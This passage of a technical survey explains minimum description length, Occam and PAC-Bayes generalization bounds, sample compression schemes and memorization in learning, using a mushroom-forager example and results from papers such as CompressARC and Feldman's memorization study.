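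To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues needed two quantities for each cue: L, the description length of the rule, and D, the remaining bits per label. They estimated L with the prequential code. For each cue, they shuffled everything else in the data so that only that cue could help, then trained new networks from scratch on larger and larger samples. Each network predicted the next block of labels, and L was the total number of extra bits these predictions took compared with the fully trained network. They measured D on fresh images. They also included partly trained networks, which might have learned only a crude version of digit shape, as candidates with shorter descriptions and lower accuracy.

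They then trained separate networks on the full data at many sample sizes and measured how far accuracy dropped when they shuffled one cue across the test images. They defined the observed switching point as the sample size at which the drop for one cue overtook the drop for the other. In both experiments the networks switched where the theory predicted. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings, which included different amounts of noise and from 1 to 100 watermarks per environment. In the watermark experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sample sizes, so trained networks also favored the coarse rule in a middle range.

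The networks gave up the colour cue sooner when it was noisier, and took longer to start using the watermarks when there were more of them. According to the paper's main text and formula, a more complex feature delays the switch, although one figure caption gives the opposite. A longer description of the complex rule makes the formula's numerator larger. If the forager's fine rule took 2,100 bits to describe instead of 1,100, the switch would come at 5,000 labels instead of 2,500.

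The agreement is good, but part of it comes from how Marty and colleagues measured simplicity. They defined a cue's description length by how quickly networks learn it, and then predicted which cue similar networks would learn. So the result supports the trade-off between a rule's description length and its accuracy, but it does not show that networks follow an independent standard of simplicity. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating a description length requires training a network from scratch many times.

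Marty and colleagues point out another limitation: their candidate rules use entirely separate features. The theory therefore predicts an abrupt switch from one cue to another, but the real networks changed gradually, probably because a mixed rule can use part of a new cue while still benefiting from the old one. When many partly useful features interact, there may be no single dominant cue to switch from.

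The benchmark also shows that the most accurate rule for the training data is not always the one a person would want. A digit's shape determines whether it is at least 5, and a rule based on shape would still work with unfamiliar watermarks. But a network with enough data switches from shape to the watermarks, because they predict the training labels better. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can act as a kind of regularization, a pressure towards simpler solutions. They call memorization "rational" when there are very few examples, for the same reason that the forager with 100 mushrooms does best to keep a list.

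They also suggest that pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large body of other data, shortens the description of complex rules, so the network can adopt them after fewer new examples. Without pretraining, a few examples should rarely be enough to justify a rule unless its description is very short.

### Learning from a single puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to learn from a handful of examples by compression alone. ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles, with 400 public training puzzles and 400 for evaluation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as extending a green line and turning it whenever it meets a wall. The solver must produce the output for a new input. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) had already applied a two-part code to the same collection.

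The aim is to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with any grid in place of the missing output. A program that uses the puzzle's rule is shorter than one that stores the known grids, and the rule will probably fill in the missing grid correctly. Searching through all programs is not feasible, so Liao and Gu use a neural network, called CompressARC, which turns random numbers into grids. They count the bits needed to pick out suitable random numbers and the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network by small adjustments, then reduces the total as far as it can. They count no bits for the missing grid, so the network can fill it in whichever way gives the shortest description of the known grids.

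CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, for about 20 minutes. In December 2025 Liao and Gu reported that it solved 80 of the 400 evaluation puzzles (20%) and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the work won third place in the competition's paper awards. Large models do far better. OpenAI's o3, which trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% in 2024, though on a different set of puzzles. The more relevant comparison is with a standard image network that Liao and Gu also trained on one puzzle at a time, which solved 0.75%.

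In one puzzle, a grid of lines divides the picture into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on which side of the picture it is on. The network began with 18 arrays of random numbers in which it could store information about the puzzle. By the end of training, 14 held none. The other four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is very close to how a person would describe the puzzle. In some repeat runs, one of these four arrays also lost all its information and the network then usually failed, which shows that the pressure to compress can remove distinctions the answer depends on.

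It is hard to say how much of the 20% is due to compression. The total that CompressARC minimizes leaves out the network's parameters, which it learns afresh for each puzzle, and the network's design, which Liao and Gu built by hand for these puzzles and improved using the training puzzles. The design treats a puzzle the same way after a rotation, a flip or a swap of colours, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a grid by one pixel. The image network that CompressARC beat differed in both design and objective, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The result does show that a preference for short descriptions can be enough to generalize from two or three examples if the code suits the problem.

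### What the description keeps

MDL uses only lossless codes, so it seems to have no connection with abstraction. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original document but keeps all of its information.

The learner discards information when it predicts. With 1,000 labels, the forager's shortest description takes 600 bits, of which 100 state the coarse rule and 500 record which mushrooms depart from it. Together they reproduce every label, but the 500 bits describe mushrooms the forager has already picked. Only the rule helps with a new one, and it ignores 14 of the 20 features. Grünwald describes the two parts as the structure in the data and the noise, and notes that sending only the hypothesis would be a form of lossy compression. Someone who received only the hypothesis could generate data that look typical of the original but could not recover it.

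Grünwald stresses that data which look noisy under one set of hypotheses may be highly compressible under another. The forager's 500 bits of exceptions at n = 1,000 include most of what the fine rule will later explain. To find the fine rule, the forager must still have the full records, because that rule needs four of the features that the coarse rule doesn't use. A forager who had kept only the six features in use would have to collect new records. So moving from a coarse rule to a fine one as data grow works best for a learner with plenty of memory.

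A learner can also get a short description without settling on one rule. At n = 2,500 the coarse and fine rules each take 1,350 bits. A code that averages the probabilities the two rules give to the data, weighted by their priors, takes 1,349 bits, because adding two equal probabilities doubles the total and so saves one bit. Averaging over all the rules never takes more bits than the best two-part code built on the same priors. A learner that is able to keep every rule therefore can't shorten its description by picking the coarse one and dropping the rest.

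## What Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds prove

A short total description shows that a rule accounts for the mushrooms already in the basket better than a plain list does. The forager also wants to know how often the rule will be wrong about the next mushroom. The Occam bound limits this by linking two error rates. Training error is the share of the n examples that a hypothesis gets wrong, and true error is its probability of getting a new case from the same source wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

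true error ≤ training error + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

L(h) is the description length of h in bits, and δ is the risk the forager accepts of drawing a misleading sample. Unless the sample is misleading, the true error of h exceeds its error on the sample by at most the square root term.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, so it gives no guarantee for a forager who learns in one forest and eats in another.

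Suppose the forager writes down a single rule before picking any mushrooms. Each mushroom then tests the rule like a toss of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the training error on n mushrooms is below the true error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With 1,000 mushrooms, there is less than a 0.7% chance that the rule looks at least 5 percentage points more accurate than it is.

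This reasoning fails if the forager picks the rule after seeing the mushrooms. If 1,024 people each toss a fair coin ten times, on average one of them gets ten heads. In the same way, out of 1,024 worthless and unrelated rules, on average one classifies all ten mushrooms correctly, and a forager who keeps the best-fitting rule will keep that one. So the forager needs a margin that holds for all the rules at once.

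Because the code satisfies the Kraft inequality, the quantities 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 over all hypotheses. The forager can therefore divide the total risk δ among the rules, giving rule h the share δ × 2^(−L(h)). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the margin in the formula. By the union bound, the probability that at least one rule exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most δ. If every rule stays within its margin, so does the one the forager picks, however the forager picked it.

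With δ = 0.05, a hypothesis of 1,000 bits has a margin of about 0.19 with 10,000 examples and 0.019 with 1,000,000. A hypothesis that stores n arbitrary yes/no labels needs at least n bits. Its margin is at least about 0.59 however large n is, so even with no training errors its guarantee is worse than random guessing.

Here are the guarantees for the forager's two rules, if their training errors are 11% and 1.3%.

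| Mushrooms (n) | Coarse rule (100 bits) | Fine rule (1,100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The fine rule has the better guarantee from about 19,500 mushrooms on, although its total description is already shorter from 2,500 on. The bound needs more data to favor the fine rule because Hoeffding's inequality allows the same margin for luck whether a rule's error rate is 1% or 50%.

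At n = 1,000 the forager could also append the coarse rule's 110 exceptions, identifying each by its 20 features. That would remove every training error but add 2,200 bits to the rule's description, raising the upper bound on its true error from 0.30 to 0.89.

### When a rule fits every example

The margin shrinks much faster if some rule makes no mistakes at all, which learning theorists call the realizable case. A rule with true error ε gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ × 2^(−L(h)) and applying the union bound as before gives, for every rule that fits all the examples,

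true error ≤ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples perfectly has a true error of at most 7%, compared with 19% under the general bound. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 70,000 examples, compared with 3.5 million under the general bound.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the consequence for a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data. If the true rule takes k bits, the learner's choice takes at most k bits, because the true rule is a candidate. So about k/ε examples, plus a term for the confidence level, are enough for a true error of ε. This number depends on the true rule's length, not on how many longer rules the learner's language can express.

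The idea goes back to *Occam's Razor* (1987), by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. They used Leslie Valiant's definition of learning, which requires a learner to find an approximately correct rule with high probability and in a reasonable amount of computing time. They showed that a learner meets this definition if it can quickly find a nearly minimal hypothesis that fits its observations. Requiring only a nearly minimal hypothesis helps because finding the shortest one can take far too long.

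The rule can also grow with the data, and the margin still goes to zero as long as L(h) grows more slowly than n. For example, a rule of 10√n bits grows from 1,000 bits at 10,000 examples to 10,000 bits at 1,000,000, while its margin falls from 0.19 to 0.06. A learner can therefore move to finer rules as data come in and still have a guarantee at each step.

### PAC-Bayes and regions of hypotheses

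The Occam bound penalizes a hypothesis by the number of bits needed to specify it exactly. This is awkward for a rule with continuous parameters, because specifying a real number exactly can take infinitely many bits. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply the penalty to a distribution over hypotheses instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", after Valiant's definition.

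The learner fixes a prior P over hypotheses before seeing the data. Afterwards it chooses any distribution Q it likes, and for each prediction it draws a hypothesis at random from Q. In one standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

Both averages are over hypotheses drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It measures how far the learner has moved from its prior. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero, but the learner has learned nothing. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis with prior weight 2^(−L(h)), the divergence is L(h) ln 2, and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes the Occam bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

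Between these extremes, a broad region of good hypotheses takes fewer bits than a narrow one. Suppose the rule is "poisonous if the cap is wider than c", and the prior spreads c evenly from 0 to 16 centimetres. If every threshold between 6 and 8 centimetres works well, Q can cover that whole range, which is an eighth of the prior's, and this takes 3 bits. If only a range 1/64 of a centimetre wide works, it takes 10 bits. For a rule with 100 such numbers, the totals are 300 and 1,000 bits. With 10,000 examples, the margins are about 0.10 and 0.19.

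In neural networks, researchers call such broad regions flat minima. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) write in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the PAC-Bayes framework can account for the benefits of flat minima, as well as for networks' resilience to noise and their compressibility. Researchers rely on the same idea to compute bounds for real networks with many more parameters than examples.

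A learner that settles on a broad region of parameters discards detail about those parameters, not about its inputs. The forager who leaves the threshold vague between 6 and 8 centimetres still measures every cap. A rule with 100 parameters specified this vaguely could depend on all 20 features of a mushroom and treat hardly any two mushrooms alike. So a small PAC-Bayes complexity term, like a short code, doesn't show that a learner's concepts are coarse.

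### Who decides what is short

The derivation of the Occam bound used only one property of the code, the Kraft inequality, so short descriptions need not go to natural or simple rules. Before going into the woods, the forager could give a one-bit name to a table of a million random answers. At n = 1,000 that table's margin is only 0.04. But the table will get about half the mushrooms wrong, so the bound on its error will be about 0.54, which is valid but no use to the forager.

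Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces this point back to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity was only incidental to his own results. He would have reached the same conclusions for any other set with the same number of hypotheses. Simplicity matters in these results only because there are few short descriptions. Daniel Herrmann made the point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that chooses from small sets of complicated hypotheses and gets a parallel guarantee. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), a research note, also disputes the common idea that such results explain or prove Occam's razor.

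The forager must still assign the short names before sampling. If it could write a table to match 1,000 mushrooms and then call that table "1", the formula for perfect rules would put the true error below 0.4%, even if the labels were coin tosses. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel with the same title as the earlier paper, answers that the guarantee concerns probabilities before sampling, relative to choices made before sampling. If the forager had named that one table in advance, its chance of matching 1,000 coin tosses would have been 1 in 2^1,000. Likewise, the 95% in "with 95% probability" describes how often the whole procedure succeeds over many samples, and turning it into confidence about one particular rule takes a further step in the argument.

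Sterkenburg defines simplicity for whole classes of hypotheses, because a single hypothesis is simple only relative to a code. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of cases that its members can label in every possible way. The 20 rules of the form "poisonous if feature k is present" have a VC dimension of at most 4, because labelling five mushrooms in every possible way would take 32 rules. The class of all tables can label all the mushrooms in every possible way. The VC dimension doesn't depend on how the rules are written, and it can be much larger than the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

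Sterkenburg's core argument has two premises. The first is that a learner that picks the best-fitting rule in a class has a guarantee of coming close to the best rule in that class, whatever the source of the data, only if the class has finite VC dimension, and that the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls. The second is that a learner should want such a guarantee. He concludes that a learner should express what it already knows as a class that is as simple as it can manage. The simplest possible class would not work, because it contains a single rule and leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg calls the guarantee model-relative, meaning that the best rule in the class may still be a bad one.

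The sequel covers learners whose class is too rich for this. Such a learner can divide the class into a series of simpler ones and minimize the training error plus a penalty for the complexity of the class it picks from. Vladimir Vapnik called this structural risk minimization. Sterkenburg defends it as a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe that the world is simple. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, the error term is a little over half of what it would be without the division if the best rule is in the 25th class, and only about 2% larger if it is in the 100th. A poor fit or a very complex final class is a sign that the learner's starting assumptions were bad.

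These bounds give a good reason to have a preference among rules and to choose it before seeing the data, but they don't give a reason to prefer coarse concepts. A class that contains only the odd-number rule (poisonous if an odd number of the 20 features are present) and its opposite has a VC dimension of 1, even though both rules use every feature.

### A universal language, up to a constant

One way to avoid choosing a code is to use a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Programs written in one such language can run in any other through a translator, which is itself a program of fixed length c. Switching languages therefore changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

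The constant c hardly matters when n is huge, but it can be decisive when n is small. If c is 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes, which is short for a translator), a rule that takes 100 bits in one language may take 10,100 in another.

| Examples (n) | Margin at 100 bits | Margin at 10,100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0.006 |

With 1,000 mushrooms, the choice of language determines whether the forager has any guarantee. So the appeal to a universal language is weakest when data are scarce, which is when a learner most needs its inductive bias. Also, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers find upper bounds on it by compressing things as well as they can. Sterkenburg doubts that Kolmogorov complexity is an objective measure of complexity.

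### The no-free-lunch theorem and real data

The no-free-lunch theorems may seem to rule out guarantees like these. Wolpert's version is about average performance over all possible problems. A later version, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, shows without averaging that for every learner there is a problem on which it probably does badly but which another learner would solve perfectly.

The Occam bound is compatible with both, because it holds even in worlds where nothing can be learned. Suppose the labels of 1,000 mushrooms are coin tosses and the forager can choose among 2^100 unrelated rules of 100 bits each. The best-fitting rule will get about 32% of the labels wrong. Adding the bound's margin of 19 percentage points guarantees an error of at most 51%, and the true error is 50%. So the bound guarantees success only if a short rule fits the data, and the theorems show that in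 most conceivable worlds none does.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that the real world is not like those worlds. They first prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, stated in terms of compression. On n random labels, a classifier that takes K bits to describe can save only about K/n bits per label compared with guessing. With 10,000 labels, a 1,000-bit classifier can save only about a tenth of a bit per label.

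Goldblum and colleagues then looked for larger savings in real data. They trained small neural networks on a range of tables from a public repository and used each network to encode its table's labels. They counted the bits for the labels the network predicted badly, for its compressed parameters, and for the code needed to run it. On most tables, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels. The labels of image collections also compressed well, and they could rule out with extremely high confidence that the labels were random.

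They also tested networks whose built-in preference did not suit the data. They turned rows of tables about things like airline delays into small images, with one pixel for each column, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. These networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is meaningless for columns of a table. The networks still did well, and Occam bounds computed from their compressed size came close to their actual error. Language models were also biased towards simple sequences. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even GPT-2 networks with random, untrained parameters produced repetitive sequences more often than chance.

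This is good evidence that one general preference for short descriptions suits many problems people care about, but it doesn't prove that the preference suits all of them. People chose what to record in those tables and which questions to ask, and they may have left out problems for which no short rule exists. Engineers also developed these networks over decades by keeping what worked. Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are better when the learner's assumptions match the world, and Goldblum and colleagues show that in many cases these assumptions do match.

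Goldblum and colleagues also question whether a learner with little data needs a small set of hypotheses. They fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grew with the square of its degree. This polynomial matched or beat a low-degree one when data were scarce, and an unpenalized high-degree one when data were plentiful. The learner had fine hypotheses available throughout but needed more evidence before it used them.

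The bound also shows why choosing among many models adds little to the margin of error, which depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. Picking the best of 100 million models on 20,000 fresh examples gives a margin of about 2.4 points at 99% confidence. Goldblum and colleagues give the looser figure of 3.4.

### Beyond the source of the examples

The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source, and a short rule can fail badly elsewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues give an example with networks of points. The positive training cases are rings with two marked points opposite each other, and the negative cases are pairs of separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule is that the two points lie opposite each other on one ring. The rule "the two points are connected" is coarser and usually shorter, and it also fits every example. A learner that prefers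 short descriptions will choose it and wrongly accept a ring whose marked points are close together.

They also tested this on arithmetic. Two networks of the same design learned to evaluate nested expressions step by step. One read all the written working so far. The other read only the part for the current subproblem, so it treated all workings that shared a subproblem as the same. This grouping is a coarse concept in the sense used here, though it came from the designers, not the learner.

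In theory, the network that reads everything can imitate the restricted one, which ignores the surroundings, with a description longer by a constant factor. Their Occam guarantees therefore differ by no more than about that factor. On test expressions from the training source, the restricted network needed fewer examples in the middle of the range, but with enough data both were nearly perfect. The Occam bound gives no guarantee outside that source, and there the difference was very large. When the workings were between one and a half and two times as long as any in training, the restricted network got 99.6% of answers right and the other got 14.2%. The answers were single digits, so guessing would get about 10%.

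### Shortness, coarseness and memory

These derivations do not involve the learner's memory. L(h) is the length of the rule the learner predicts with, so a forager who uses the 100-bit rule gets the same guarantee whether or not it keeps its notebook of all 1,000 records. The bounds prove that a short description, in a code fixed before the data, is sufficient for generalization however much memory the learner has.

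Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds do not require the rule to be coarse. The odd-number rule, which uses every feature, takes 20 bits in a code that suits it. If it fits 1,000 mushrooms without a mistake, its true error is at most 1.7%. For a coarse rule of 100 bits that fits just as well, the bound is 7.2%.

The bounds also do not prove that a learner without a short description will fail. The forager can predict each new mushroom from the most similar ones in the notebook. Its hypothesis then includes the whole notebook, 21,000 bits in all, and the Occam margin is 2.7, which guarantees nothing. The predictions may still be good if similar mushrooms tend to be equally poisonous. An upper limit on error cannot show whether learning from few examples ever requires compression.

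## Whether learning from few examples requires compression

Showing that scarce data force a learner to abstract requires the converse of the Occam bounds, which is that a learner must compress its data to generalize well. Whether this holds depends on whether the thing to be compressed is the hypothesis, the list of examples, or the information about the sample that remains in the trained model.

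### Short rules with a list of exceptions

Blumer and colleagues studied Occam algorithms, which are fast learners whose hypotheses fit all n examples and grow in complexity more slowly than n. Such algorithms generalize, and in 1990 Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*. It covers classes that are closed under exception lists, meaning that reversing a rule's answer on a finite list of cases gives another rule in the class. Decision trees and Boolean formulas meet this condition, but rules that look at a single feature do not, because "poisonous if it has gills, except for these three mushrooms" looks at more than gills.

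*On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) sets out the construction and extends it to the usual definition of an Occam algorithm. The learner treats its sample of n mushrooms as the whole wood, draws mushrooms from that sample at random, and aims for an error rate ε that shrinks slowly as n grows. Its rule then gets at most εn of the sample wrong, and a list of exceptions corrects those. The learner's running time limits the length of the rule. If that time grows in proportion to 1/ε, choosing ε = 1/√n keeps both the rule and the list from growing faster than √n. There are then at most 100 exceptions for 10,000 mushrooms and 1,000 for a million.

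The hypothesis is short, but it still reproduces every label in the sample. Because the exceptions single out individual cases, the final rule can make finer distinctions than the one the learner started with. The proof also relies on limited computing time, rather than limited data, to keep the rules short.

More importantly, the theorem implies only that if some fast learner succeeds on a class of rules, then some fast learner succeeds on it with short hypotheses. Other successful learners may use long ones. For example, a forager who has found a good rule predicts just as well if they keep the whole notebook along with it.

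### Keeping a few examples

Littlestone and Warmuth proposed another kind of compression in 1986, the sample compression scheme. A compressor takes the labelled sample and keeps at most k of the examples, sometimes with a few extra bits. A reconstructor receives only what the compressor kept and must produce a rule that correctly labels every example in the original sample. The limit k must not depend on the size of the sample.

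Suppose mushrooms are poisonous exactly when their caps are wider than some unknown threshold. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, the compressor keeps the widest safe one, at 6.9 centimetres, and the narrowest poisonous one, at 7.2. The reconstructor puts the threshold halfway between them and recovers the other 998 labels. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, give the case of a rectangle in the plane, where four positive examples, one for each side, are enough to recover the labels.

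Littlestone and Warmuth proved that such a scheme implies learning. Moran and Yehudayoff sketch the argument in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015). If the positions to keep are fixed in advance, say the 3rd and the 500th mushroom, the other 998 are a fresh test of the rule built from those two. The rest of the argument follows the Occam derivation for rules without mistakes. There are about 500,000 ways to keep two or fewer mushrooms out of 1,000, so the true error is at most 1.6% with 95% confidence. Unlike the Occam bound, this guarantee doesn't weaken if the forager measures caps to more decimal places.

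A short list of retained examples is not a coarse concept, because the compressor discards some records and keeps the others complete. The reconstructed rule is coarse in the cap example, but it need not be. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if an odd number of the features in some unknown set are present. At most 20 well-chosen mushrooms from the sample determine the labels of the rest, because each remaining description is a sum modulo 2 of some of the chosen ones, and its label is the same sum of their labels. Yet the rule may depend on all 20 features.

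Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every learnable class of yes/no rules has a compression scheme. About thirty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff proved that every such class has one whose size is at most exponential in the class's VC dimension, however large the sample.

Their proof starts from a learner that needs only about d examples to get two thirds of cases right, whatever the source. So however the mushrooms in the sample are weighted, some rule built from about d of them is right on two thirds of the weight. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, then gives one mixture of rules in which at least two thirds of the rules are right about each mushroom. A limited number of rules drawn from the mixture keeps this share within 1/8 of its original value, so it stays above one half. The compressor keeps the examples behind those rules, with a note of which examples belong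 to which rule. The reconstructor rebuilds the rules and takes a majority vote, which can draw finer distinctions than any one rule.

Cai and colleagues reduced the size of the scheme to about d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, with a proof that they say an AI system obtained autonomously. Whether a number proportional to d is always enough remains open. The constants matter to a learner with few examples. Those in the 2026 proof allow a scheme to keep more than two billion examples when d = 1, although a threshold needs only two. It could therefore keep an entire sample of 1,000 mushrooms and still meet the bound.

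David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*, prove that, for any number of possible labels, a class is learnable exactly when a scheme can reduce a sample of n examples to roughly log n of them. Cai and colleagues note that with infinitely many labels, at least one learnable class has no scheme of fixed size, so the number of examples kept must sometimes grow with n.

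Exact compression fails when the answers are quantities. If the forager has to guess cap widths with a single number and is scored by squared error, the best number for the sample is its mean. David and colleagues show that no scheme that keeps half the sample or less can always recover the exact mean, because there are more possible means than possible messages. But if the widths are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mean of some selection of 100 records has an average squared error on the full sample within 0.01 of the best.

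They also prove the converse, that every learnable problem allows this approximate kind of compression. If a learner reaches error ε from m examples, the compressor can run it on random selections of m examples from a larger sample. At least one selection must give a rule with error at most ε on the whole sample, and the compressor keeps that one. The converse is therefore close to a restatement of what learning from m examples means. It applies to a learner with more examples than it needs, so it gives no reason for a learner short of examples to discard anything.

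### Thresholds and PAC-Bayes

A learner needs only about log(1/δ)/ε examples to find a good threshold for the cap-width rule. Livni and Moran (2020) showed in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalize moving away from the prior, cannot prove this.

*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) states that for every learning algorithm there is a source, with labels that some threshold predicts perfectly, on which either the learner's loss is above 1/4 or its divergence from the prior is arbitrarily large. This holds even if the prior is chosen with full knowledge of the source. Roughly, the learner doesn't know on what scale the cases lie, so on some scale its threshold depends heavily on which mushrooms it happened to pick, and nobody can predict that before sampling.

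Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) show in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that on a line with 2^d positions, an accurate learner's output must reveal on the order of log log d bits about its sample. Ignoring constants, that is about 2 bits for a line with a million positions and about 4 bits when d itself is a million. This amount grows without limit as d increases, but it is tiny on any scale a forager could measure.

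Thresholds therefore compress to two retained examples, but no fixed number of bits relative to a prior is enough for every threshold. *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) similarly measures compression by how much information a learner's output carries about its sample. It reports that learning implies compression on average over tasks, but not in the worst case.

### Details that a learner can't yet discard

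Brown and colleagues give a much larger lower limit for a different kind of task. In one version, the learner has to name a specimen's species from d yes/no features. Each species has fixed values for a few of the features, and the rest vary at random. There are so many species that a sizeable share of the specimens in the sample are the only ones of their species.

Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must encode in its model on the order of n × d bits about its sample. The whole sample is n × d bits, so this is a constant fraction of it. They measure this by I(X; M | P), the information that the model M gives about the sample X to an observer who already knows the source P. The observer knows the facts about the species, so the measure counts only detail about particular specimens, most of it irrelevant to naming anything.

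For example, suppose there are 20 features, of which five are the same in every member of a species and the other 15 are set by coin tosses. The forager can't tell from one specimen which five are fixed. A second specimen of that species will match the first on 12.5 features on average, compared with 10 for an unrelated one. If the forager had recorded only eight features chosen at random, the averages would be 5 and 4, making the two kinds of specimen harder to tell apart.

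Each further specimen of the species rules out about half of the irrelevant features that still look fixed. After five specimens, only about one of the 15 still looks fixed, and the forager can drop the others. In this task, the learner has to keep the detail until it has enough data to form a coarse concept. Brown and colleagues show the same pattern for some of their tasks. At the smallest sample size n₀ that gives a certain accuracy, the model has to hold on the order of n₀d bits, where d is the number of features. With plenty of data, it needs only on the order of n₀ log n₀ log d bits. For 1,000 examples with a million features, and ignoring constants, that is a drop from a billion bits to about 200,000.

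The binning example gave the opposite result because that learner knew from the start that neighbouring inputs have similar outcomes. The species learner doesn't know which features it can ignore. Brown and colleagues assume that the species are independent of one another, which greatly simplifies text or images. They think weaker versions of their result would hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also concludes that memorizing data is necessary in problems with many yes/no features and a single relevant example.

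### Rare subtypes seen once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studies the memorization of labels rather than whole examples. Image classifiers of the time typically got 95 to 100% of their training labels right, even when they were right on only 50 to 80% of new cases, so they must have memorized many labels, including wrong ones. Feldman attributes this to natural categories having many subtypes, most of them rare. "Bird", for example, covers hundreds of species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky.

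His basic model has N subtypes, and all members of a subtype have the same label. The learner cannot reliably predict the label of a subtype it hasn't seen, and it doesn't know how common any particular subtype is. The model draws each subtype's frequency at random from a list, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. The learner receives n examples, in which some subtypes appear exactly once.

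Remembering the label of such a singleton helps if the subtype accounts for about one case in n, because more members of it will probably turn up. If the subtype is far rarer, remembering the label gains almost nothing. But one example doesn't reveal which kind of subtype it came from, so the learner has to remember all the singletons or risk losing the useful ones. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × E[number of singletons the learner gets wrong],

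τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype. The quantity α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that the subtype appears exactly once in n draws. So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subtypes that appear once, which is what the learner loses by getting one of them wrong. The full theorem has similar terms for subtypes seen twice, three times and so on. If all the labels are correct, the best learner therefore fits every example.

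Suppose half of a forager's mushrooms come from 500 subtypes with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 each, and half from 50,000 subtypes with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 each. A sample of 1,000 mushrooms will contain about 679 singletons, whose subtypes have an average frequency τ₁ of about 0.00028. About 184 of the singletons belong to the more common subtypes. The other 495 belong to the very rare ones and are almost useless to remember. A forager who forgets all the singletons and guesses when those subtypes appear again will be wrong half the time, which adds about 9 percentage points of error. Nearly all of that error comes from forgetting the 184 useful singletons, but the forager can't tell which ones they are.

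Feldman's example uses 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, with the i-th most common subtype having a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). Singletons make up about 17% of the sample, and each one the learner doesn't fit adds τ₁, about 0.47/n, to its error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%. If hardly any subtypes have frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ is negligible and forgetting singletons does little harm.

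Even when some labels are wrong, a singleton's label is worth memorizing if it is more likely to be right than any other label. The smaller its advantage over the next most likely label, the less is lost by dropping it. In a well-represented subtype, however, the other examples show when a label is wrong, and memorizing a wrong label can do harm.

Feldman also defines a memorization score for each training example. It is the probability that the trained model predicts the example's label, minus the probability that it would do so if trained without that example. A label counts as memorized if the score is high, say above 0.5. Averaged over all examples and random training sets, the score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A network that gets 100% of its training labels and 70% of new ones right has an average score of about 0.3.

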